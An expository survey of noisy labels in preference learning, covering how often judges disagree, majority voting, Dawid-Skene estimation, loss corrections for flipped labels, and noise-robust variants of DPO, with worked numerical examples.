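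A response with little data can receive a very high score by luck, for example by winning its only comparison, and further comparisons among other responses won't correct the score. To guard against this, Zhu and colleagues subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate before choosing. The loss then falls as 1/√n. They argue that RLHF's penalty for moving a language model far from its starting point serves a similar purpose.

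Even with good coverage, extra comparisons bring diminishing gains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a simplified setting in which rewards follow a bell curve. The largest possible improvement over the starting model grows only as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, and a limit on how far training may move the model can cap the improvement sooner. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise this ceiling by about 41%. The same growth rate holds with perfect labels and with Bradley–Terry noise. It also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, in which a large reward model supplied the true scores and simulated noise made about a third of the labels wrong.

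### How often judges disagree

Studies of real judges usually measure agreement because the true ranking can't be observed. Some report the share of identical verdicts, while others report a coefficient such as Cohen's κ, Fleiss' κ or Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

Experts can agree well on specialised questions. For *SciArena* (2025), researchers compared AI-generated answers to questions about scientific literature. A second expert from a closely related field judged 400 of the pairs and agreed with the first 82% of the time. When the original experts judged pairs again after at least two weeks, they made the same choice 94% of the time. Three of the project's authors reviewed votes from the public. Of the 133 votes they could assess, they considered 9% wrong and another 17% debatable.

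Longer tasks seem harder to judge consistently. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work from their own occupation without knowing which came from an AI system. Experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, although a first review took 109 minutes on average. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. When other experts reviewed tasks where a human professional's work had been preferred to GPT-5's, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's version.

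Much of the disagreement between annotators is over responses of similar quality, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three people rated each of 400 pairs of responses for dementia caregiving. Their agreement (κ) was 0.78 when the pairs compared a specially trained model with a much weaker one, but 0.43 when the other model was strong. An AI judge matched the human majority on 81.3% of pairs. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), six people compared 120 pairs of answers. The researchers excluded one annotator who agreed less with the rest, and agreement among the other five (α) was 0.47. In 63% of disagreements between two of these annotators, one called a tie and the other chose a winner. When both chose a winner, the average κ was 0.68.

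Crowd workers often differ from experts more than AI judges do. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compares ratings of summaries. On consistency, the crowd's median rating had an α of −0.35 with the experts, against 0.65 for the AI model Gemma 3, but on fluency the crowd and both AI judges agreed with the experts less than expected by chance. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) covers text-labelling tasks from 14 papers, with 20 texts from each. The average α with human coders was 0.329 for AI models and 0.199 for crowd workers, and the AI models agreed with the coders more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 papers. Both studies concern ratings or labels for single texts, so the gap may be different for preference comparisons.

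AI judges also disagree with one another. In *MindTailor* (2026), three AI judges compared emotional-support responses. Any two of them gave the same verdict 66–76% of the time, depending on the pair, or 82–91% when neither called a tie. For comparison, *MindTailor* cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues in which humans agreed about 63% of the time with ties included and 81% without.

High raw agreement can partly reflect a shared tendency to favour one side. In *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), AI judges agreed on 78% of comparisons but had a κ of only 0.39. People disagree less on narrower questions. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people answered yes or no to whether a response broke a specific rule, and they agreed with one another 88.9% of the time and with an AI judge 86.7% of the time.

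### Agreement is not accuracy

Two judges who agree may both be wrong. If each errs independently with probability η, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = (1 − η)² + η² = 1 − 2η(1 − η).

Two judges who each err independently 20% of the time agree 68% of the time. An agreement rate of 82% implies an error rate of either 10% or 90%, but does not show which.

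This calculation treats every pair as equally difficult. If difficulty varies, but on any given pair the judges are equally reliable, err independently and are wrong at most half the time, their average error rate lies between (1 − √(2a − 1))/2 and 1 − a. It reaches the upper limit when the judges are always right on some pairs and guess at random on the rest. For example, if they guess on 36% of pairs, they will agree 82% of the time and err 18% of the time.

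| Judges | Agreement | Error rate if all pairs are equally hard | Error rate if pairs are obvious or coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, *SciArena* | 82% | 10% | 18% |
| Experts, *GDPval* | 71% | 18% | 29% |
| People without ties, 2023 study quoted in *MindTailor* | 81% | 11% | 19% |
| AI judges, *From Feelings to Metrics* | 78% | 13% | 22% |
| People on yes-or-no questions, *EUDAIMONIA* | 88.9% | 6% | 11% |

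The formula assumes two possible verdicts, so the figures are only approximate where judges could also call a tie.

An older and widely used range for preference noise seems to be based partly on treating disagreement between people as error. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the noise rate in common preference data at 20–40%. Its figure for crowd workers, 19–37%, comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues and matches the rates at which people in that study disagreed with one another, 19% without ties and 37% with them. If the judges were independent and usually right, their average error rate would be at most 19% and could be as low as 11%.

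Experts' errors also make an AI grader look less accurate than it is. If *GDPval*'s experts each err independently 18% of the time, even a perfect grader would agree with them only 82% of the time. On the same assumptions, the automated grader's 66% agreement implies an error rate of about 25%, not the 34% at which it disagrees with the experts.

Judges who make the same mistakes can agree perfectly at any error rate. Two judges who always prefer the longer response will agree on every pair, however often the shorter one is better. An expert who judges the same pair twice is likely to repeat any mistake that comes from a mistaken belief, so the 94% self-agreement in *SciArena* mainly puts an upper bound on the number of careless slips. If two experts both overlook a misplaced decimal point in one answer's dose and prefer that answer for its clearer wording, their agreement will make the wrong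 label look reliable.

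## Combining several judges who disagree

When judges err independently, a vote among them can be more accurate than any one of them. Suppose five judges each choose the worse of two responses 30% of the time. The majority is wrong when three, four or five of them err, which happens with probability

10(0.3)³(0.7)² + 5(0.3)⁴(0.7) + (0.3)⁵ = 0.163.

The vote therefore cuts the error rate from 30% to 16.3%. *Repeated Labeling Using Multiple Noisy Labelers* (Ipeirotis, Provost and colleagues, 2010) shows how much this gain depends on the judges' accuracy. If each judge errs 10% of the time, a vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and adding more judges helps little. If each errs 60% of the time, a vote of five is wrong 68% of the time.

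### One item five times, or five items once?

Five labels on one item cost as much as one label on each of five items. With random errors, the number of items a learner needs is proportional to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is now the error rate of the vote. The last two columns are multiples of what the learner would need with perfect labels:

| Labels per item | Error rate of the vote | Items needed | Labels needed |
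|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 5 | 16.3% | 2.2 | 11.0 |
| 11 | 7.8% | 1.4 | 15.5 |

Having five judges vote on each item cuts the number of items needed by a factor of about 2.8, but each item then needs five labels, so the total number of labels rises by about 76%. It is therefore more efficient to use extra labels on new items than to label the same items repeatedly.

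Part of the reason is that keeping only the majority label discards the margin of the vote. With these judges, 44% of items split 3–2, and the majority is then right only 70% of the time, the same as a single judge. A unanimous vote is right 98.6% of the time.

The same holds for test sets, where repeated labelling is common practice. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don’t Label Twice*, ask how to find the better of two classifiers with a fixed budget of labels. Let q be the chance that one label is right and M the chance that a vote of m labels is right. They show that

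(2M − 1)/(2q − 1) < √m

for every m above 1, so the vote never strengthens the signal enough to pay for its extra labels. This comparison uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose, so they also prove the result with exact error rates for large budgets. For small budgets, they checked nearly five billion settings by computer, and single labels consistently did best.

For training, *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) derives an error bound that is lower for labelling many examples once than for labelling fewer examples several times, whenever judges are right at least 82.5% of the time. In its experiments, single labels also gave better results with much less accurate judges. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 labelled three times. Dorner and Hardt cite that work as evidence that single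 labels are better for fine-tuning language models at realistic noise levels.

### When repeated labels are worth buying

This assumes that new items are free. If each item costs as much as c labels, then at 30% noise, collecting three labels per item is cheaper than collecting one when c exceeds about 0.97, and collecting five is cheaper than collecting one when c exceeds about 1.2. A language model can generate a new pair of responses for very little, but an item that includes hours of a professional's work costs far more than a label.

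Repeated labels also help when a developer wants to know a classifier's accuracy and not just its rank. If labels are wrong 10% of the time, a classifier with a true error of 10% appears to err on 18% of items. If each label is instead the majority vote of five judges, the apparent error falls to 10.7%.

A test set can need several labels per item to rank two classifiers correctly, if the label errors favour the worse one. In the example from the discussion of Massart noise, the first rule errs on 5% of items, all of which have perfect labels, and the second errs on 10%, all of which have a noise rate of 40%. With single labels, the second rule looks better. A majority vote over fifteen labels per item lowers the noise rate on the difficult items to 21%, and the first rule then looks better. Numerical ratings can require even more judges. For one error measure on DICES, a collection of safety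 ratings of chatbot conversations, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items.

A developer could spend less by buying two labels per item and a third only if the first two disagree. This gives the same verdicts as a vote of three, but at 30% noise it takes an average of 2.42 labels per item. That reduces the cost in the table from 9.3 to 7.5, still above the 6.3 for single labels. Choosing more carefully which items to relabel may make repeat labels as economical as single ones. In a simulation that started with 500 labelled examples and 1,500 unlabelled ones, *ActiveLab* (2023) let an algorithm choose between labelling new examples and getting second opinions. The resulting model was at least as accurate as one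 trained only on new examples, and its advantage grew as the annotators became less accurate.

Differences in skill between judges are another reason to have several of them label each example, but a simple majority is then a poor way to combine their labels. If three judges are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority is right 78.8% of the time, which is less often than the best judge alone. The developer would do better to use only that judge's labels, but has to know which judge is best.

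### Estimating the judges without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where the true answer to a question may be unavailable. Their model gives each judge a *confusion table*, which lists the probability that the judge gives each label, for each possible true label. For yes-or-no labels, the judge's false positive and false negative rates determine the whole table. The model assumes that a judge's table is the same for every item and that, once the true label is fixed, the judges err independently.

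If the tables were known, finding the most probable labels would be easy, and if the true labels were known, so would estimating the tables. *Expectation–maximisation* (EM) alternates between the two:

1. Take the majority label on each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Estimate each judge's confusion table by counting how often the judge gave each label when the guess was + and when it was −.
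3. For each item, calculate the probability of each true label t. It is proportional to the overall share of t, multiplied by the probability, from each judge's table, of the label that judge gave.
4. Return to step 2, but let an item that is + with probability 0.9 count as nine tenths of a + and one tenth of a −.

Suppose judges A, B and C label twenty items. The table shows the ten items that most of the judges labelled +. The other ten have the same patterns of labels, with + and − swapped.

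| Labels from A, B, C | Items | Chance of + after round 1 | Chance of + after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| + + + | 4 | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| + + − | 3 | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| + − + | 2 | 84.0% | 82.1% |
| − + + | 1 | 50.9% | 39.2% |

Among these ten items, A disagrees with the majority once, B twice and C three times, so the first estimates of their error rates are 10%, 20% and 30%. On the last item, A's − divides the odds of + by 9, while B's + multiplies them by 4 and C's by 7/3. The resulting odds of + are 1.04 to 1, almost even. The next estimates of the error rates are 10.6%, 24.0% and 36.8%, and the method then chooses A's − over the + given by B and C.

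With further rounds on the same data, A's estimated error rate falls to zero, which is hard to believe after only twenty items. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* notes that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in the 1979 paper, and prefers Bayesian estimates for this reason. EM can also converge to a local optimum, so its result can depend on where it starts.

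Even so, Dawid and Skene's method usually improves on a plain vote. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) compares the two on labels from Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The error rate fell from 21.3% with the plain vote to 12.0% with Dawid and Skene's method on 108 bird images, from 10.3% to 7.3% on 800 questions about whether one text implies another, and from 34.9% to 30.0% on 19,033 judgements of search results.

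### Why three judges are enough

Agreement between judges can reveal their error rates because accurate judges agree more often. Suppose each judge has a single error rate, the same for both labels. For judges A and B, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement is

s_AB = (1 − 2η_A)(1 − 2η_B).

With two judges, this is one equation in two unknowns. A third judge gives three equations in three unknowns, and

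(1 − 2η_A)² = s_AB · s_AC / s_BC.

If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, then s_AB = 0.48, s_AC = 0.32 and s_BC = 0.24. The square of one minus twice A's error rate is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so A's error rate is 10%. The same steps give 20% for B and 30% for C.

As with two judges, the developer has to assume that the judges are better than chance, because agreement alone cannot rule out the opposite solution, here error rates of 90%, 80% and 70%. Ibrahim and colleagues give similar conditions for estimating full confusion tables. At least three judges must label enough of the same items, their errors must be independent given the true label, and each judge's labels must give some information about every distinction between classes. The correct label must also be the most likely one in each row of the tables, so that the developer can match each estimated class to the right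 label.

With only one label per item, there is no agreement to measure, and EM rates every judge as perfect. Khetan and colleagues avoid this by training a classifier on the noisy labels and comparing each judge's labels with the classifier's predictions. In their simulation, only a fifth of the judges were competent and the rest guessed. Standard EM worked better with five labels per item than with one, but their method did best with one. Differences in accuracy between judges are therefore a reason to collect repeated labels only if the developer has no other way to assess the judges.

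A judge's errors may also follow a personal rule, so asking the same judge again gives the same label. Zhang and Conitzer (2019), in *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments*, model each judge as applying a distorted version of the target rule with no other errors. One label from each of many judges is then enough to identify the target as the rule with the fewest disagreements, provided the judges' rules are on average closer to the target than to any other rule in the class. The judges' systematic errors average out if different judges make different ones.

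### When every judge makes the same mistake

Suppose every judge chooses the wrong response on 10% of items, such as those with a misplaced decimal point, and each errs independently 30% of the time on the rest. A majority vote of five judges is then wrong on 24.7% of all items, and a vote of eleven is wrong on 17.0%. Adding more judges brings the error rate closer to 10%, but never below it.

Dawid and Skene's method cannot detect the problem, because unanimous wrong labels look exactly like unanimous right ones. It can also underrate the most accurate judge. Suppose twenty judges share the mistake, a twenty-first always notices the decimal point, and all of them err independently on 10% of the other items. The true error rates are 19% for each of the twenty and 9% for the careful judge. But the method treats the consensus as the truth, so it estimates about 9% for the twenty and 19% for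 the careful judge, and gives less weight to the only judge who could have corrected the others. If judges differ in their values, the method can likewise count a minority's values as errors.

*Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) defends the independence assumption by arguing that crowd workers generally do not know one another and work in different places. This rules out copying, but people who have never met can hold the same misconception. Ibrahim and colleagues describe methods that sort judges into groups with correlated answers and treat each group as having one opinion. These methods can help when only some groups make the mistake. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes a plain majority vote as robust when the model is wrong, whereas Dawid and Skene's estimator is sensitive to such errors. But no way of combining the labels can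 correct a mistake that all the judges share.

### Reliability estimates in preference training

Ordinary DPO treats a 3–2 vote between two responses the same as a unanimous one. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) instead fit a confusion table for each annotator, with three labels (first response better, second response better, or tie). They drop the comparisons the model classifies as ties and give the others more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. They report better results than standard methods.

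Their weighting is cautious and never gives a comparison less than half the maximum weight, even when the annotators are evenly divided. It can also undervalue good evidence. Suppose three annotators with reliability 0.6 choose one response and two with reliability 0.9 choose the other. The reliabilities on each side sum to 1.8, so the formula treats the comparison as evenly split. In the two-label version of Dawid and Skene's model, if both responses were equally likely to be better beforehand, the two more reliable annotators have about a 96% chance of being right.

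A single reliability score also ignores what an annotator knows about a particular question. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's choice is likely to match their true preference, given limits such as gaps in knowledge. In a test with unreliable annotators, the adjusted model placed more value on factual accuracy than existing methods did. The adjustment needs outside information about what annotators can judge, which Dawid and Skene's method lacks when everyone shares a mistake.

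### Choosing whom to ask

Estimates of annotators' reliability can also help decide who labels what. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues assume that annotator j prefers the better response with probability σ(β_jΔ), where Δ is the reward gap between the two responses and a larger β_j means fewer mistakes. They find that the annotator who makes fewer mistakes is often less informative, because mistakes give information about the size of the gap.

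One label from an annotator with reliability β carries β²p(1 − p) of information about the size of the gap Δ, where p is the chance of a correct choice. For a gap of 2, an annotator with β = 1 provides about 90 times as much information as one with β = 5, because the latter almost never errs on such a pair. For a gap of 0.2, the annotator with β = 5 provides about 20 times as much. A developer would therefore send close comparisons to the more reliable annotator. Barnett and colleagues assume that each β is known in advance and is the same for every question. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) lets reliability vary with the topic and chooses the conversation and the annotator together.

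Cost also affects which judges to use. Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, consider each annotator's price when deciding whom to ask and when, and *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) adds the choice between a person and a language model. In experiments on five yes-or-no tasks, *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced good labels at $1 and weak ones at $0.10. Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture worked best between $256 and $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that.

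The switch to good labels at larger budgets suggests that the weak labels contained systematic errors, which more of the same labels could not average out. If the errors had been purely random, ten weak labels would have been worth more than one perfect label at any budget, as long as fewer than about 34% of the weak labels were wrong.

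## Correcting the training loss for wrong labels

A vote among judges removes some wrong labels before training begins. A developer who knows how often labels are wrong can instead keep every label and change the *loss*, which measures how badly a prediction fits a label. Training reduces the average loss, so the developer needs a new loss whose average on noisy labels matches the average the original loss would have on correct ones.

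### Undoing a known flip rate

Suppose a model gives each traveller a score t, positive for a suspected smuggler and negative for anyone else. With the label y written as +1 or −1, the *logistic loss* is

ℓ(t, y) = ln(1 + e^(−ty)).

For a smuggler with a score of 2, the loss is 0.127 if the label is right and 2.127 if it is wrong. If 20% of labels are wrong, the average loss is 0.527. Raising the score to 4 would lower the loss with a right label to 0.018 but raise the average to 0.818. The average is lowest at a score of about 1.39, so wrong labels stop the model from becoming as confident as it should.

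Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, look for a corrected loss ℓ̃ that averages to the clean loss, whichever label is the true one. For a uniform noise rate η, this gives two equations:

(1 − η)ℓ̃(t, +) + ηℓ̃(t, −) = ℓ(t, +)

(1 − η)ℓ̃(t, −) + ηℓ̃(t, +) = ℓ(t, −)

Their solution is

ℓ̃(t, y) = [(1 − η)ℓ(t, y) − ηℓ(t, −y)] / (1 − 2η).

At a score of 2 and 20% noise, the corrected loss is −0.540 for a label that matches the score and 2.794 for one that does not. If the traveller is a smuggler, the average is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, which equals the clean loss. The corrected loss divides by 1 − 2η, as does the method for recovering clean averages from noisy statistical queries.

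The method also covers class-conditional noise. Let ρ₊ be the share of smugglers whom the search clears and ρ₋ the share of innocent travellers whom it accuses. Then

ℓ̃(t, +) = [(1 − ρ₋)ℓ(t, +) − ρ₊ℓ(t, −)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

and swapping the signs gives ℓ̃(t, −). The correction works whenever ρ₊ + ρ₋ is below 1. The official could miss 60% of smugglers and still learn the right rule, as long as the searches falsely accuse fewer than 40% of innocent travellers and the official knows both rates.

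Natarajan and colleagues offer a simpler alternative for class-conditional noise, weighting the two kinds of mistake differently. Suppose ρ₊ = 0.3 and ρ₋ = 0.1. A traveller with an even chance of being a smuggler then has a 40% chance of a + label, so the official should accuse anyone whose chance of a + label is above 40%. Giving errors on + labels a weight of 0.6 and errors on − labels a weight of 0.4 moves the threshold from 50% to 40%.

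### The price in variance

The corrected loss has the right average but varies more from label to label. For the smuggler with a score of 2, the clean loss is always 0.127, and the corrected loss behaves as follows:

| Noise rate | Loss if the label matches | Loss if it contradicts | Standard deviation | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.123 | 2.377 | 0.75 | 56 |
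| 20% | −0.540 | 2.794 | 1.33 | 178 |
| 40% | −3.873 | 6.127 | 4.90 | 2,400 |

Natarajan and colleagues' bound on the learned rule's excess loss grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), so the number of examples needed to keep the bound small grows with the square of that factor. For uniform noise, the square is the familiar 1/(1 − 2η)².

The corrected loss can perform poorly on small datasets when many labels are wrong. The researchers flipped labels in six standard datasets and trained with the corrected logistic loss. On 270 records of heart patients, accuracy against the correct labels was 83% with 20% of labels flipped but only 57% with 40% flipped, about what a model would score by always guessing the more common class.

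A flexible model can also exploit the correction. For the logistic loss, the formula simplifies to

ℓ̃(t, y) = ℓ(t, y) − ηty / (1 − 2η).

The extra term is linear, so the corrected loss is still convex, but it has no lower bound. A network that memorises every training label, right or wrong, can make its training loss arbitrarily negative by raising its scores. The correction is right on average only for a score that does not depend on whether that particular label was flipped.

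### Losses that need no correction

A loss is *symmetric* if ℓ(t, +) + ℓ(t, −) equals a constant C at every score t. Uniform noise at rate η changes its average to (1 − 2η)ℓ(t, y) + ηC, which is lowest wherever the clean loss is lowest, so the learner doesn't need to know η. Counting disagreements is a symmetric loss, which is why Angluin and Laird's official could ignore the noise rate when choosing a rule.

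The logistic loss is not symmetric, since its values for the two labels sum to 1.39 at a score of 0 and 2.25 at a score of 2. A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line. *Skeptical Deep Learning with Distribution Correction* (2018) credits van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson with proving in 2015 that one such loss, the "unhinged" loss 1 − ty, tolerates uniform noise. Training with it requires limiting the size of the weights, because otherwise the loss can fall without bound.

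Most standard convex losses have no such protection. Natarajan and colleagues cite a 2010 proof by Long and Servedio that random label noise can defeat any *boosting* method that minimises a convex potential. Boosting builds an accurate rule by adding up many weak ones, and a convex potential is a type of penalty that levels off at zero as the score improves.

An example modelled on theirs describes each traveller by two measurements. A quarter of travellers have (1, 0), a quarter have (0.01, 0.05) and half have (0.01, −0.01). All are smugglers, and a rule that checks whether the first measurement is positive identifies everyone. With correct labels, minimising the logistic loss also gives a perfect rule. With 20% of labels flipped, the weights that minimise the average loss are about 1.44 and 13.7. These give the last group a score of −0.12, so the rule lets half of the smugglers through,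 and more data will not correct this error.

The noisy loss is lowest when every score is about 1.39. The first group fixes the first weight near that value, so the second group needs a large second weight to get a reasonable score, and that weight makes the last group's score negative. The corrected logistic loss and the unhinged loss both classify all three groups correctly.

A more flexible model could have scored each group separately and avoided the problem. This may be why Natarajan and colleagues got good results without any correction on one curved, two-dimensional dataset, using an ordinary support vector machine (a standard classifier). Its accuracy was 90.8% with clean labels and 88.5% when 40% of the labels were flipped.

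### Correcting the prediction instead of the loss

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the correction to neural networks and more than two classes. Patrini and colleagues call Natarajan and colleagues' approach *backward correction* because the method works back from the noisy label to the clean loss. Their alternative, *forward correction*, applies the noise to the model's prediction and compares the result with the noisy label.

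A score of 2 means an 88% chance that the traveller is a smuggler. At 20% noise, the chance of a + label is 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12, or about 73%. The forward-corrected loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.32 for a + label and 1.30 for a − label. The loss on any label is never negative and never exceeds −ln 0.2 = 1.61.

Forward correction has a weaker guarantee than backward correction. The corrected loss has the same best predictor as the clean loss, provided the network can represent it, but its average over the label noise does not equal the clean loss at every score. Forward correction nevertheless worked better in Patrini and colleagues' experiments.

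Correcting the loss does not prevent memorisation. At 20% noise, a model that knows every true label but cannot predict the flips has an average loss of 0.50, while one that memorises the noisy labels can reach 0.22. *Label Noise* (2023) limits overfitting by putting a lower bound on the loss during training, since an average below the minimum achievable without predicting the flips means that the model is fitting the noise.

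### What flipped preferences do to a reward

DPO already uses the logistic loss. Let y_w be the response that the label prefers and y_l the other one. The model's reward gap in favour of the label is

m = β[ln(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − ln(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))],

where π gives a response's probability under the model in training, π_ref gives it under the starting model, and β controls how closely the two must agree. The DPO loss is −ln σ(m), which equals ln(1 + e^(−m)).

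A correction should preserve the Bradley–Terry randomness in judges' choices, because it carries information about the size of the reward gap, and remove only additional flips, such as those from a misread instruction or a mistaken click.

If the true gap is 4, judges choose the better response 98.2% of the time. Flipping 20% of the labels reduces this to 78.9%, which is what Bradley–Terry predicts for a gap of ln(0.789/0.211), or about 1.3. With enough labels on every pair, uncorrected DPO would learn this smaller gap.

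There are two ways to modify the loss for a noise rate η. Eric Mitchell's *conservative DPO* (cDPO), from 2023, uses *label smoothing*, which treats each label as partly wrong:

−(1 − η) ln σ(m) − η ln σ(−m).

*Robust DPO* (rDPO), from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applies the 2013 correction:

[−(1 − η) ln σ(m) + η ln σ(−m)] / (1 − 2η).

The formulas differ in the sign of the second term and in the division, but they have very different effects. With 20% of labels flipped and η set to 0.2, a model with unlimited data that can fit each pair separately learns these gaps:

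| True gap | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 4 |
| 8 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 8 |

All three losses preserve the order of every pair. But DPO shrinks a gap of 0.4 by about 40% and a gap of 8 by more than 80%, so the model barely distinguishes a good response from an excellent one. Smoothing makes this worse by adding noise to labels that are already noisy.

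Wrong labels can make a reward model rank responses in the wrong order when pairs share features, as they do in real reward models. The smuggler example applies here if we treat its two measurements as differences in two features between the better and the worse response. Suppose the true reward is 1,000 times the first feature. Every reward gap is then at least 10, so judges almost never choose the worse response. After 20% of the labels are flipped, a Bradley–Terry reward model that weights these two features will rank half of the pairs in the wrong order, even with unlimited data.

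### What each loss guarantees

When each pair has only one label, DPO is more likely to exaggerate gaps between responses than to shrink them. *Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) explains that DPO assigns rewards that trend towards infinity because nothing in the data contradicts the single label. It proposes training the language model to match the probabilities from a separate reward model instead.

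Smoothing helps with this problem. The cDPO loss for a single label is lowest at a gap of ln((1 − η)/η), or 1.39 at η = 0.2, so minimizing the loss does not push the gap beyond that value. However, cDPO does not recover the clean reward.

For any fixed model, rDPO's expected loss equals the DPO loss on unflipped labels. Chowdhury and colleagues use this to prove a bound for models that weight d known features. If the compared responses cover the features well, the shortfall in reward from learning with n comparisons is at most on the order of √(d/n)/(1 − 2η). By this bound, rDPO needs 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data, the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's sample size.

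The effect on individual labels is less reassuring. Suppose the first response is clearly better and the model already gives it a lead of 2. The table shows how strongly each label pulls the model towards the response marked as better. A negative number means the label pushes the model away from that response.

| Loss, with η = 0.2 | Pull of a correct label | Pull of a flipped label | Average pull towards the better response |
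|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.12 | 0.88 | −0.08 |
| cDPO | −0.08 | 0.68 | −0.20 |
| rDPO | 0.45 | 1.21 | +0.12 |
| Forward correction | 0.09 | 0.23 | +0.02 |

The average gradient under rDPO is the same as DPO's would be without flipped labels. But a flipped label produces a larger gradient under rDPO than under any of the other losses, and the method relies on four correct labels to outweigh it. If those labels belong to other pairs, the model must generalise from them. If the model memorises individual labels instead, it will learn the flipped label with more confidence than under plain DPO.

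### Experiments with flipped labels

Chowdhury and colleagues tested their method on continuations of film reviews. They generated four continuations of each opening with GPT-2-large and used a sentiment classifier to rank them by how positive they were. They dropped pairs with similar scores, flipped the labels on 40% of 10,000 remaining pairs, and trained on the result. After 1,000 training steps, the average reward, out of a maximum of 1, was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.88 for DPO and 0.83 for cDPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. When they trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, rewards were 0.94 with the unbiased correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.78 with neither.

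This advantage does not appear in every setting. Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, flipped 40% of the training labels in a multilingual dialogue dataset. They measured the *win rate*, the share of prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's preferred one. The win rate was 58.0% with DPO and 57.4% with rDPO for an 8-billion-parameter model, and 60.2% and 59.9% for a 12-billion-parameter model. An unbiased loss evidently does not necessarily produce a better model from a finite dataset, and rDPO's higher variance is one possible reason.

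Flipped labels do more harm when many labels are already wrong. Gao and colleagues treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model's preferences as the truth and used DPO to train a much smaller language model to write summaries and dialogue. They compared uniform flips, Bradley–Terry choices with extra randomness, and choices based on scores with random errors. Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Some later papers, including *ROPO* (2024), quote only the steepest of these figures.

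The acceleration fits the theory, since the factor 1/(1 − 2η)² rises from 1 to about 6 as noise goes from 0% to 30%, and from 25 to 100 as it goes from 40% to 45%. At 45% noise, DPO still improved on the starting model.

Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of noise at equal noise rates. None of the three makes judges systematically prefer the worse response, so the result doesn't show that only the noise rate matters. Dropping pairs with a small reward gap helped against the second and third kinds, which mostly affect close pairs, but not against uniform flips, which are as common among clear pairs as close ones. This filter used the true reward model, which a developer would not have.

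For some data, the loss needs no correction even at high noise rates. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse the early stages of training with DPO and similar losses, assuming that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new examples stays near zero until the noise rate η comes close to 1/2. With looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2η)²), where a larger γ means a tighter cluster.

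They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements about different traits, with noise rates from zero to 50%. The model's representations separated statements about "willingness to make acausal trades" much more clearly than statements about "desire to remove safety precautions". Accuracy began to fall at a higher noise rate on the first trait than on the second. The pattern was similar whether the flips were uniform or followed a Bradley–Terry model with extra randomness.

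Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when flip rates vary between examples, with the average rate in place of η. That cannot be true in general, because the average can be low even when most labels in one group of examples are wrong, as with Angluin and Laird's two kinds of traveller.

### Ignoring labels that the model finds implausible

Under DPO, a label that contradicts the model affects training more strongly, up to a limit, as the model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. In robust statistics, a method is *redescending* if the influence of an outlier falls back to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that DPO, cDPO, rDPO and two other variants lack this property, and propose *Hölder-DPO*, which has it.

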